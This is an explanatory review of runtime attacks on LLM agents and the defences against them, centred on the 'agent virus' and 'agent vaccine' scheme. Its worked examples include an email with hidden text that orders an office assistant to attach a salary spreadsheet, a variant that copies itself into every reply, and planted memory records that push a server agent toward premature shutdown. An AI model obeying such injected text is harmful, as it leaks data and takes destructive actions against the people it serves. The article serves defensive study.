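# Agent viruses and agent vaccines: classifying runtime threats to LLM agents and the defences against them

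## How LLM agents are attacked while they run

A large language model (LLM) predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is software that runs such a model in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can act as well as answer. Agents now write code, browse the web, plan trips and deal with email. Most of these jobs require an agent to read text that strangers wrote. An attacker can therefore put text aimed at the agent in a web page or an email, without needing access to the model or the computer it runs on.

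Most security researchers call these attacks prompt injection. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a broader vocabulary, in which any attack on a running agent is an "agent virus" and a defence prepared against a known type of attack is an "agent vaccine". Other researchers would rather limit what a deceived agent can do, or train the model to resist attacks. The dispute is partly about how agents work and partly about what "virus" already meant in computing.

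### One turn of the loop

Take an office assistant, an agent with access to one worker's mailbox and to the company's shared files. The worker types a request: answer the routine emails that came in overnight. The request goes to the harness, which is the software around the model that builds its prompt, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, split an agent's loop into six steps. For the office assistant they run like this:

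1. The harness collects the system prompt, which the assistant's developer wrote, and the worker's request.
2. It may fetch further text from a document store, such as the company's guide to answering suppliers.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next.
4. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its settings: open the unread messages, say.
5. The harness passes the call to the mail program, which runs it.
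6. The result, in this case the text of the emails, joins everything collected so far, and the loop goes back to the document store.

The model only ever produces text. An email goes out because the harness treats some of that text as a command and executes it.

Everything the model works from is in its context window. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use for one call, including both input and output. According to the same article, each new user message goes to the model with the earlier messages and tool calls, and an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. So by the time the assistant drafts its third reply, the window holds the developer's rules, the worker's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and the full text of every email it has opened. The harness saves the notes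 from memory and puts them into later windows, so a hostile sentence that gets into memory reappears in later sessions.

Many tool descriptions reach the model's context window through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP began inside Anthropic and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 (GitHub, *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, 2025). The official MCP specification classifies descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

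Wang and colleagues grade these inputs by trust. The system prompt and the user's request are trusted, and the results of tool calls are untrusted. The document store falls in between, because most researchers trust it but some attacks go through it. These grades are the researchers' own, however, and in the context window the inputs form a single sequence with only textual separators between them.

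### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Engineers have solved the same problem in older technologies. Callers could once control the telephone network by whistling into the handset, because commands and voices travelled on the same line. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how phone companies ended this in the 1980s with Signaling System 7, which put the commands on a separate channel. Databases can be attacked in a similar way through SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the form's contents as commands.

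Inside an LLM there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an order in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model has no built-in reason to treat that line differently from the recruiter's own words. Developers label the parts of a prompt with delimiters, role markers and warnings in plain English. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. They are more text in the same context window, and an attacker can imitate them.

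*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and a dataset for estimating it from the model's outputs. Every model tested scored poorly. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) either failed to help much or made the models less useful.

Those models date from 2024, and some of the same researchers have since changed the architecture. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. Models tuned this way separated instructions from data substantially better with no loss of performance, and did better on prompt injection benchmarks even without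 dedicated safety training.

This suggests that something can be done inside the model, but the improvement is one of degree. A parameterised query rules out the confusion, whereas a rotated embedding gives the model a clearer signal that it still has to learn to use. David C expects that developers may never fully close the gap, and he would rather they thought of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. The office assistant fits this description well because it can open the shared files and the sender of an email can't, so the sender's best route to the files is through the assistant.

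### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text meant to override or extract the developer's rules. Early research assumed the attacker was always the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text arrives in the data. The paper demonstrated such attacks against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications the researchers had built on GPT-4.

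Greshake and colleagues' list of delivery routes is still a good guide. An attacker can leave malicious text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it. They found that text on a page could steer the Bing chat sidebar reading that page, even when a person couldn't see the text. An attacker can also send the text by email, trick a user into pasting it, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also noticed that the attacker often doesn't have to script the attack. Stating the goal may be enough, because the model works out the steps.

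Research has shifted toward indirect injection. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025 and counted 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect, with the newer work on agents mostly in the indirect group. The attacks in 30 of the papers aimed to hijack what the system does, while those in only four aimed mainly to steal information. Wang and colleagues add that theft and hijacking increasingly go together, since a hijacked agent can send files out.

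The office assistant faces that combination. Suppose one of the overnight emails looks like a supplier's query about an invoice. A paragraph below the signature, in white letters on a white background, contains an order to find the latest salary spreadsheet in the shared files and attach it to the reply. This paragraph is the payload, the content the attack delivers.

In the single-target version of the attack, the payload contains nothing else. The assistant opens the email, and the paragraph enters the context window along with the supplier's query. The model then writes a call to search the shared files, and the harness runs it because the worker has given the assistant access to them. The spreadsheet enters the window, the model writes a reply with it attached, and the harness sends the reply, which completes the attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns customers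 about nearly the same case, with bank statements in place of salaries. It advises them to avoid very broad requests, such as reviewing all emails and taking whatever action is needed, because these make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. OpenAI also wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use the technique in significant numbers.

In the self-propagating version, the hidden paragraph has one more sentence, an instruction to copy the whole paragraph into every reply the assistant sends that day. The spreadsheet leaks as before, but the worker's colleagues and customers also receive ordinary-looking answers with the payload inside, and any of them who uses a similar assistant may pass it on. For the attack to keep spreading, the recipient must have an agent that reads the message, the model must follow the instruction, and the copy must be intact enough to work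 on the next model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an email client which both reads and sends messages could carry an injection from user to user like a computer worm, and researchers have since built attacks of this kind.

Both versions of the attack enter through the same email and exploit the same weakness in the model, but one has an extra sentence that extends the damage from one file to an unknown number of mailboxes.

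### Poisoned training and bad goals are different problems

Both are runtime attacks because they leave the model unchanged. A new session that never sees the email, and has no trace of it in memory, behaves normally.

A training-time attack changes the model by adding examples to its training data that teach it a hidden trigger. An assistant might forward files whenever a certain invoice number appears, for example, and otherwise behave perfectly. Deleting emails or clearing memory doesn't remove the trigger, because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Wang and colleagues group poisoned training data with poisoned document stores as "supply-chain" injection. This makes sense when classifying attacks by who supplied the material, but the two need different repairs. An administrator can clean a document store in an afternoon, while a poisoned model needs retraining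 or replacing.

"Training-time" refers to when the attacker acts. A defence against runtime attacks still counts as one even if the developer applies it during training, for example by teaching the model to ignore hidden instructions.

Misaligned goals can cause harm without an attacker. They arise when training leaves the model with a tendency to pursue something its developers and users don't want. If the office assistant leaked the salaries because it had come to favour open pay, no filter on incoming email would have helped. Shen and colleagues stress that a fully aligned agent can still be hijacked, because an attacker can exploit its obedience and access. They treat protection from outsiders and stability of goals as two ends of one continuum. The distinction still matters in practice, because a leak caused by an email needs a different remedy from one caused by the model's own dispositions.

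### What "virus" and "immune system" meant before agents

Fred Cohen gave computing its standard definition of a virus in 1984. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), defines it as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. Cohen's sample virus looks for a program file that doesn't yet carry its marker, attaches itself to the front, does damage if some condition holds, and then lets the original program run so that the user notices nothing.

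A virus doesn't have to do damage. Cohen also describes one that asks the user's permission, compresses program files to save disk space and spreads as it does so. It is still a virus because it copies itself. By this definition, the single-target email isn't a virus, however much data it steals, but the self-propagating email is at least closely related to one.

*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines a virus as a program that inserts itself into a host program and can't run until the host does, and a worm as one that sends complete working copies of itself to other machines. Reynolds used "worm" for the program that had spread across the early internet, which the news media called a virus, but she acknowledged that some computer scientists were still arguing over the name. The hostile email has features of both. It needs a host to run it, like a virus, and once running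 it travels between machines by itself, like a worm. Both terms require copying, and the loose use of "virus" for any malicious software came from outside the technical definitions.

Cohen's account of why viruses spread fits agents better than the vocabulary does. He says viruses can spread when users share information, what reaches one user can travel on to the next, and a recipient's machine can interpret what it receives as a program. He saw no fundamental distinction between data and program, because "information only has meaning in its interpretation". An LLM that reads email is an extreme case of the third condition, since any paragraph may work as a program. Isolation was the only policy Cohen could prove safe, but he thought it unacceptable to anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

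Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* describes *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Virus scanners of the time looked for known patterns, whereas Forrest and colleagues wanted a program that learned what belonged on a machine ("self") and reacted to anything else. Their method cuts the protected data into short strings, generates random strings, and discards any that match the data. The remaining random strings become detectors. If the protected data contain 0011 but not 0111, then 0111 can serve as a detector, and it fires when someone changes 0011 to 0111. In a test on random data, 46 detectors guarding 128 strings detected a single altered string 84.3% of the time.

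*Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) extended the idea from files to behaviour by recording the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system. Several common break-ins showed up as departures from this record, though the paper calls the results quite preliminary.

They also wrote that a body able to fight only the diseases it had been vaccinated against would be much less well protected than one that could also recognise new infections. Vaccination in their sense corresponds to the scanner's list of known patterns, and they thought computers most lacked the ability to recognise new threats. They took autoimmune disease, in which the immune system mistakes self for other, as a warning. The computing equivalent is a false alarm, and they would rather let some attacks past any one layer of defence, where another layer might catch them,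 than block legitimate activity.

The task would be harder with an office assistant than it was in 1994. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the string method suits data that stay fairly stable. The assistant's context window fills every morning with new text, nearly all of it harmless and from outside, so there is much less of a fixed self to compare it with.

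## Sorting threats as viruses and defences as vaccines

Forrest's detectors guarded files and programs from the outside. In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen and colleagues want to put the defence inside the agent's loop, where it can examine the model's reasoning, the notes it retrieves and the tool calls it writes.

Shen and colleagues argue that good values don't protect an agent from hijacking, and that filters and firewalls at the edge of the system have too little information to do so. The office assistant's searches of the shared files for an invoice and for the salary spreadsheet pass through the same gateway with the same permission. The reason for each search appears only in the context window. Shen and colleagues compare older defences to a castle with ever higher walls, and theirs to a living cell. They still want alignment, and warn that an agent with strong immunity and poor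 values might put its own survival before human welfare.

The point about the two searches is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A company could bar the assistant from the payroll folder. That rule needs no access to the model's reasoning, and it works however cleverly an attacker words the email. A defence inside the loop becomes useful where a blanket rule would block legitimate work, for instance if the worker sometimes has to send salary figures to an accountant.

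Shen and colleagues present their design as the first biologically inspired defence built into an agent's reasoning loop. The claim depends on the reference to the reasoning loop, because *Cowpox*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, had already borrowed the idea of vaccination. *Cowpox* protects teams of agents that handle both images and text by sending out "cure samples" that help the agents recognise and resist an attack.

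### Defining a virus and a vaccine

Shen and colleagues define an agent virus by its attack surface, target capability, payload and exploitation mechanism. The attack surface is the part of the agent that the attack goes through, and the target capability is what the attacker wants to control. The exploitation mechanism is the weakness that makes the payload work.

An agent vaccine also has four entries: the target pattern it should recognise, the mechanism class (what kind of defence it is), the parameters (its settings) and the deployment scope (where it applies).

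*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that Shen and colleagues cite as an example of memory poisoning. In one scenario, an agent looks after servers. When a server malfunctions, the agent can inspect the logs or shut the machine down at once. Both tools are legitimate, but shutting down too early is dangerous. The attacker plants three records in the agent's long-term memory: a technical fact, a report of a past incident and a best-practice rule. All three favour shutting down, but none is an order. The next time a server malfunctions, the agent retrieves the records and concludes by itself that it should shut the machine down.

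Classified as a virus, the attack has memory as its surface, the choice of tools as its target capability, and the three records as its payload. The exploitation mechanism is the agent's tendency to treat its memories as its own experience, helped by three kinds of evidence that seem to confirm one another. In tests, the attack made agents choose the dangerous tool in up to 85.9% of tasks.

The vaccine is harder to define. Its target pattern might be any stored record that favours a destructive tool and has no trustworthy origin. Its mechanism class would be a memory rule, with a list of destructive tools and accepted sources as its parameters and this one agent's memory as its scope. An attacker can either break into the memory database and write the records directly, or talk to the agent as an ordinary user until its memory software saves them as experience. A check on new memories would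 cover records saved from conversation but miss those written directly to the database, so the harness would have to check records again whenever it retrieves them.

The harness could also require a person's approval before any shutdown. This would stop the attack without the harness having to recognise any planted records. The rule applies to tools, even though the virus entered through memory. Shen and colleagues list the surface and the target capability separately, so readers can see both places to intervene. Their scheme gives less guidance on how to choose between them.

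### Four surfaces, and what they leave out

The four surfaces are the agent's reasoning, its memory, its tools and its dealings with other agents. A vaccine for any of them can be non-parametric, which means it consists of rules, prompts, permissions or stored examples and leaves the model unchanged. A parametric vaccine changes the model's weights or internal activations. For the office assistant, the possibilities could look like this:

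| Surface | Attack | Non-parametric vaccine | Parametric vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hidden text in an email orders the assistant to attach the salary file | A filter that strips invisible text from emails | An adjustment to the model's activations while it reads emails |
| Memory | A planted note claims that the finance director approves all file requests | A rule against saving approvals that arrive from outside | Extra training to confirm remembered approvals before acting |
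| Tools | A calendar tool's description tells the model to send it the open documents | A permission that lets the calendar tool receive only dates and names | Extra training to ignore orders in tool descriptions |
| Other agents | A message impersonates the payroll department's agent | Cryptographic signatures on messages between agents | Extra training on conversations with impersonators |

Real attacks span more than one surface. The salary email reaches the model as the output of a mail tool, changes its reasoning, and may leave a note in memory, so two analysts could place it on different surfaces and both be right. This does little harm if the surfaces are a checklist of places to look, but it is a problem if each surface is supposed to need its own vaccine.

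Shen and colleagues also mistakenly list MCPInspect as an example of a virus on the tool surface. It is a defensive scanner that Li and Gao (2025) built, in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, to examine MCP servers (programs that supply tools to agents) before anyone connects them. Li and Gao found that an attacker who controls only a tool's description can steer a model into operations such as reading password files, and that the host software carries out the model's choice without checking it. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned a portion of them with MCPInspect, which found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code but only 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions.

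The word "virus" is a bigger difficulty. Cohen's definition required a program to copy itself, and some current uses keep that requirement. *Mind Viruses* (2026), for example, reserves the term for ideas or goals that propagate through multi-agent systems. Shen and colleagues drop the requirement, and none of their four entries records whether an attack spreads.

The surface for dealings with other agents includes both threats that spread and threats that don't, so it can't separate viruses from other threats. An impersonator can trick one agent into handing over data, and the attack ends there. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which Shen and colleagues also cite as evidence of a multi-agent threat, showed that a bias planted in one agent persisted, though more weakly, as it passed along a chain of six.

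The two versions of the salary email show the reverse problem. They differ only in the payload entry, and the scheme doesn't mark the extra sentence as special. Yet an administrator may need to clean up only one mailbox after the single-target version, but must find everyone who received a reply that day after the self-propagating one. A fifth entry for whether the attack makes its victims pass it on would fix this.

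The paper's reference list gives the wrong first name for all four *Thought Virus* authors, so readers should check its other citations before relying on them.

### The six layers

Shen and colleagues arrange their defences in what they call an Immune Tower:

- L0, the hardware trust root, gives each agent a cryptographic identity and proves that nobody has replaced its software.
- L1, barrier immunity, restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model decides. Certain operations run in a sandbox by default, for example.
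- L2 reacts quickly with fixed rules and the signatures of known attacks.
- L3 learns. When it meets a new attack, it produces a parametric vaccine.
- L4, ecological governance, audits how agents communicate and which of them trust each other.
- L5, collective immunity, distributes vaccines from one agent to the rest.

Shen and colleagues draw the boundary between L2 and L3 inconsistently. They describe L2 as rule-based and L3 as the source of parametric vaccines, but elsewhere they assign a parametric vaccine to L2 and call L3 the tool layer. An engineer would have to settle where the boundary lies before building the tower.

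L1 is harder to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' main argument. They point out that hostile tool descriptions can reach the context window without any flaw in the code, and they conclude that only a barrier acting before the model's reasoning can intercept them. They may well be right, but then the decisive defence for one of the four surfaces sits outside the reasoning loop, as the scheme's rivals recommend, and does not make the model harder to deceive.

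### Steering vectors and LoRA adapters

Shen and colleagues prefer parametric vaccines, and describe two kinds in detail.

The first is a steering vector. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in its context. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines activation steering as adding another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, without permanently updating its weights. Shen and colleagues write this as changing h to h + αs, where h is the activation at a chosen layer, s is the steering vector and α sets its strength.

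To find s, a developer runs the model on harmful and benign prompts and compares the activations. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the only difference was that the first number was 1 higher for harmful prompts. Then s, the vector pointing from harmful to benign, would be (−1, 0). With α set to 3, an activation of (4, 3) would become (1, 3). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and every later layer uses the altered values.

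Steering takes few resources because agents that run the same model can share one vector, but it can be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others.

The choice of prompts is also a problem for this use. "Attach the salary spreadsheet" isn't a harmful sentence, and the head of payroll might type it every month. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) point out in *StruQ* that an injected instruction can look benign, so general safety training against harmful output can't catch it. A vector that separates harmful prompts from benign ones may likewise fail to counter the salary request when it is injected through an email. The defence needs to distinguish instructions the model should follow from text it should only read.

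The second kind of parametric vaccine uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes the model's effective weights by training a small set of added numbers. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d columns, LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

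An operator can load or remove such an adapter without restarting the software that runs the model, and can use several at once as a weighted sum. Vaccines that are harmless separately may interfere when combined, so Shen and colleagues require the combination to meet the same false-alarm limit as a single vaccine.

Both methods need access to the model's internals. A company that rents its model over the internet usually can't add a vector to the activations, so it has to rely on the supplier. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave some agents without protection that better-resourced agents have.

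### The acceptance test

Vaccines can harm the agent they protect, so the scheme tests new ones. It uses three programs, which Shen and colleagues call the Harness Triad. The first searches records of the agent's behaviour for security failures and proposes small changes to the harness. The second tests each proposal, and the third writes and installs the code for those that pass. The tests run in a "Thymus Simulator", named after the organ where the body removes immune cells that would attack its own tissue. The simulator contains a growing collection of harmless agent actions.

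A candidate's autoimmunity rate, the share of harmless actions it wrongly blocks, must be below a threshold τ, which Shen and colleagues typically set between 0.01 and 0.05. A score for the consistency of the agent's reasoning must also not fall by more than a set amount.

Take a made-up vaccine that blocks 12 of 400 harmless actions:

autoimmunity rate = 12 / 400 = 0.03

It passes if τ is 0.05 but fails if τ is 0.01. If the 400 actions are a random sample of what the agent does, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the true rate could be slightly above 0.05 and even the pass is uncertain.

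A false-block rate of 3% per action also affects more than 3% of tasks, because agents work in many steps. If a task takes ten actions and each has an independent 3% chance of a false block, about 26% of such tasks will have at least one. At 5%, the loosest permitted threshold, the share is about 40%. A coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn would rarely finish without a false block. These figures are rough because blocks will tend to cluster on certain kinds of action, but judging a per-action threshold still requires knowing how long the tasks are.

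The test has three other weaknesses. First, neither condition measures whether the vaccine works. A vaccine that does nothing would pass, because it blocks no harmless actions and leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged. Shen and colleagues intend to measure effectiveness in simulated attacks, but their formal rule sets no minimum for it.

The autoimmunity rate also fits parametric vaccines badly. It counts the actions that a vaccine blocks, but a steering vector doesn't block anything. It constantly shifts the model's activations, and any damage appears as worse answers or unfinished tasks. Such a vaccine would score zero on the main measure of harm, and only the consistency score would reflect the damage.

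The last problem is the order of the steps. The published algorithm tests a candidate change to the harness, converts it into a parametric vaccine if it passes, stores the vaccine and sends it to other agents, and then checks its effects. But a LoRA adapter trained to imitate a rule can behave differently from the rule, so the adapter should go through the same test before the system stores or sends it.

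Nobody has yet run this test on a real vaccine from the scheme. Shen and colleagues describe their paper as a conceptual framework and list the missing experiments as its first limitation. They propose a range for τ but have not measured autoimmunity rates, response times, or how long attackers would need to get round a vaccine.

### Are parametric vaccines more robust?

The paper's abstract contrasts "superficial" non-parametric defences with "robust" parametric ones. Shen and colleagues argue that a parametric vaccine is more robust because it works in the model's internal representations, where attacks written into a prompt have less effect on it. This is plausible because an attacker can write that a warning in the system prompt no longer applies, but can't revoke a change to the weights that way.

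However, the non-parametric group also contains permissions, and "superficial" doesn't describe them as well as it describes warnings. The harness enforces permissions in ordinary code, so if it blocks access to the payroll folder, no wording in an email can override the block.

Existing defences don't fit cleanly into the two groups either. Shen and colleagues class StruQ as non-parametric. StruQ, built by Chen and colleagues, does include a filter that formats the incoming text without changing the model, but it also includes a model fine-tuned to ignore instructions in the data, which makes it parametric by the scheme's own definition. The mistake matters because StruQ is a parametric defence with published results, and those results are mixed. On one model, an attack that searches automatically for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time.

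*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which came after the scheme, tested the claim more directly. Russinovich built a steering-vector defence against indirect prompt injection and tried it on five models with public weights. To avoid the problem with harmful and benign prompts, he compared cases in which the model followed an embedded instruction with cases in which it resisted. The difference gives a direction in the activations that roughly means "treat this as an instruction". A direction passed only if subtracting it made the model less obedient to injected text and adding it made the model more obedient. Many candidates failed such checks, including two that cleanly separated attacks from ordinary text but had no effect on behaviour when he steered with them. One of the five models already obeyed every injection, so he could test only subtraction on it.

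In use, the defence subtracts the direction from the model's activation at every token of a tool's output, whether or not the text looks suspicious, then rescales the activation to its original length. It leaves the user's request and the system prompt unchanged. For the office assistant, this would change how the model represents the emails but not how it represents the worker's request to answer them.

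On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack, the attack success rate fell from between 10% and 49%, depending on the model, to between 0.6% and 7.9%. The models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on harmless tasks. One of the filters Russinovich compared reduced performance much more. On one model, it cut successful attacks to about 1%, but the agent kept only 58% of its normal performance.

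The results depend heavily on what the attacker wants. Russinovich distinguishes tool hijacking from parameter manipulation. In tool hijacking, the agent makes a call the attacker chose, such as sending the salary file to a stranger. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call it was already going to make but with a detail changed, such as paying the right supplier's invoice into the wrong bank account. He ran a search against the defended model that tried 24 wordings on each of 18 examples of each kind. It broke through in 3 of the 18 hijacking cases and 13 of the 18 manipulation cases. The most successful wordings were bland corrections without the authoritative tone the direction had been fitted to.

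Russinovich traces the difference to where the model makes its decision. In a hijack, signs of the decision appear while the model reads the hostile text, so steering at that point can suppress them. In a manipulation, he could detect the decision only as the model wrote out the altered detail, and steering there didn't remove it either. He suggests fixing this by tracking where each detail in a tool call came from, which is a job for the harness.

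This evidence supports part of what Shen and colleagues claim. Against an attacker program that kept rewriting its injections, steering cut the attack success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another, while defences that only add text to the prompt collapsed. SecAlign, a fine-tuned model, did better than steering on the search over wordings, with only 1 of 18 manipulation cases broken. But CounterSteer is also parametric, and that didn't make it robust to prompt-level attacks in general. The gap between 13 and 1 broken cases is between two parametric defences. Russinovich designed CounterSteer, built four of the test sets himself and wrote his own versions of two competing defences, so an independent replication would carry more weight.

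Steering also doesn't cover cases in which the user has handed over authority. If a worker tells the assistant to do whatever an attached document requires, obeying the document is what the worker asked for. In the AgentDojo test, every attack that survived steering on one of the two main models was of this kind. The office assistant would often face such cases, because answering an email usually means doing some of what the sender asks.

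Non-parametric defences can handle some of these cases, and they can also learn. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the agent a library of "antibodies", which are written records of attack patterns. Each antibody describes the action a piece of text is meant to make the agent take, the persuasion it uses, and its effect on the current task. The antibody also lists conditions that must hold, exceptions for harmless cases, and a response, such as removing a sentence or asking the user to confirm.

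An antibody responds when its match score reaches a threshold. Suppose the assistant has an antibody for outsiders who request internal documents, and a new email matches its three descriptions at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. If all the required conditions hold, the score stays at 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.7 the assistant asks the worker before it sends anything. If only half of them hold, the score drops to 0.4 and the antibody does not respond. A single exception, such as the worker's earlier approval of this accountant, sets the score to zero. When the user marks a response as a false alarm, the system narrows the antibody, adds an exception or raises the threshold. The system therefore corrects autoimmunity during use, whereas Shen and colleagues test for it before release.

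Weng and colleagues use "vaccine" for a small set of general, human-written antibodies installed before the agent meets any attacks. When the library started empty, without a vaccine, the cumulative attack success rate was 35.0% after five attacks and 6.1% after 80. By then the library held an average of only 2.44 antibodies, and 89.9% of encounters reused an existing one. Across three benchmarks, a combined score for security and usefulness averaged 81.1%, compared with 36.6% for the best competing defence. These figures can't be compared with Russinovich's, because the measures and most of the tests differ, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a defence is superficial unless it changes the model.

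The system creates a new antibody only after the user confirms that an attack got through, so the worker would have to notice that the salary file had gone out.

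## Sorting threats by entry point and limiting what an agent can do

Other researchers assume that some attacks will always get through, and focus on limiting what a deceived agent can access, send or delete.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the best case for this view. Early injections were blunt commands planted on web pages, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people. OpenAI reproduces one such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025. The email follows up on some restructuring materials, lists a few tasks for the week, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to take an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee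 process.

Little in that email would look odd in an office inbox. To catch it, a filter would have to check whether the restructuring was real and whether the compliance system existed, but it usually has access only to the email. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, and reports that filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary don't usually catch attacks this well developed.

Companies already face this problem with human staff. A support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a customer who is lying, so the payment system caps the refund, which limits the loss even if nobody detects the lie.

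A defender also has fewer tools to restrict than malicious requests to recognise. An attacker can ask for a salary spreadsheet in endless ways, but the office assistant might have a dozen tools, and only a few of them can send anything out of the company. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a standard method from security engineering, to find the dangerous combinations. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the system, such as an incoming email, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message. An attack needs both, so a defender who can't control what comes in through the source can still restrict the sink.

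OpenAI presents these limits as an addition to training. It says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that the limits stop the rest. It gives no figures for either claim, so readers can't check how many attacks each defence stops. Guarding the sinks also requires someone to decide in advance which actions are dangerous and in what circumstances.

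### Data attacks and tool attacks

Sorting attacks by where they get in helps to put controls at the right points in the loop. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats everything an agent picks up while running as its supply chain. Developers of ordinary software choose its libraries before release and can check them, whereas an agent chooses many of its sources and tools as it runs. In the paper's example, a travel agent looks for a hotel near a conference in Berlin, reads a blog that promises a corporate discount, and installs a code library the blog recommends, although nobody had vetted the blog or the library when the agent went into service.

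Yang and colleagues divide data attacks by how long they last. Transient context injection lasts only until the session resets. Persistent memory poisoning corrupts a document store or the agent's long-term memory and can affect many later sessions. The distinction helps an administrator decide what to clean up, since a new session clears the hidden paragraph in the salary email but not a note that the assistant saved after reading it.

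They divide tool attacks by stage:

- In discovery, the agent decides which tool fits its need. Models sometimes invent plausible names for software packages, and an attacker can register those names in advance. He can also write a tool description that matches common requests better than the genuine tool's does.
- In implementation, the agent has picked the tool it meant to pick, but the code is bad. It may contain a hidden trigger, or installing it may bring in a malicious component.
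- In invocation, the tool and its code are both sound and the agent misuses them. It may have more authority than the task needs, or an attacker may have changed a detail such as the recipient's address.

Each stage has its own usual control. A list of approved tools protects discovery, signed inventories of software components protect implementation, and narrow permissions protect invocation. Separating the stages is more useful to an engineer than the virus and vaccine scheme's single "tools" surface.

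The salary email still appears in two places. It enters as a transient data attack and causes harm at invocation, when the assistant uses its legitimate access to fetch and send the file. This overlap isn't a problem here, because the stages are successive points at which the harness could stop the attack, and the harness needs to stop it at only one.

Yang and colleagues also name a pattern that joins the two halves, the viral agent loop. Agent A takes in a payload P and, by using a tool, writes something Δ (an email, a wiki page, a code file) into the shared environment. The loop closes if Δ contains P and agent B later retrieves Δ:

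A reads P → A writes Δ, where Δ contains P → B reads Δ

Of the two salary emails, only the self-propagating one is written to meet this condition.

The definition is a little too broad, though, because it requires B to retrieve the payload but not to obey it. Many mail programs quote the original message under each reply, so if a colleague is cc'd, the single-target payload also reaches the colleague's assistant, even though it contains no instruction to copy anything. Whether a payload spreads therefore depends on the mail program's settings as well as the attacker's wording.

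### Which catalogues mark an attack that spreads

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than thirty attack techniques in four domains. Input manipulation covers prompt injection and similar attacks, and model compromise covers hidden triggers and poisoning. System and privacy attacks include data leaks through side channels, and protocol vulnerabilities are flaws in standards such as MCP. The domains mix runtime attacks with attacks on training. They also separate closely related attacks. Memory poisoning is listed under model compromise, although it leaves the model unchanged, while the poisoning of document retrieval is listed under system and privacy attacks. None of the four domains is specifically for attacks that spread.

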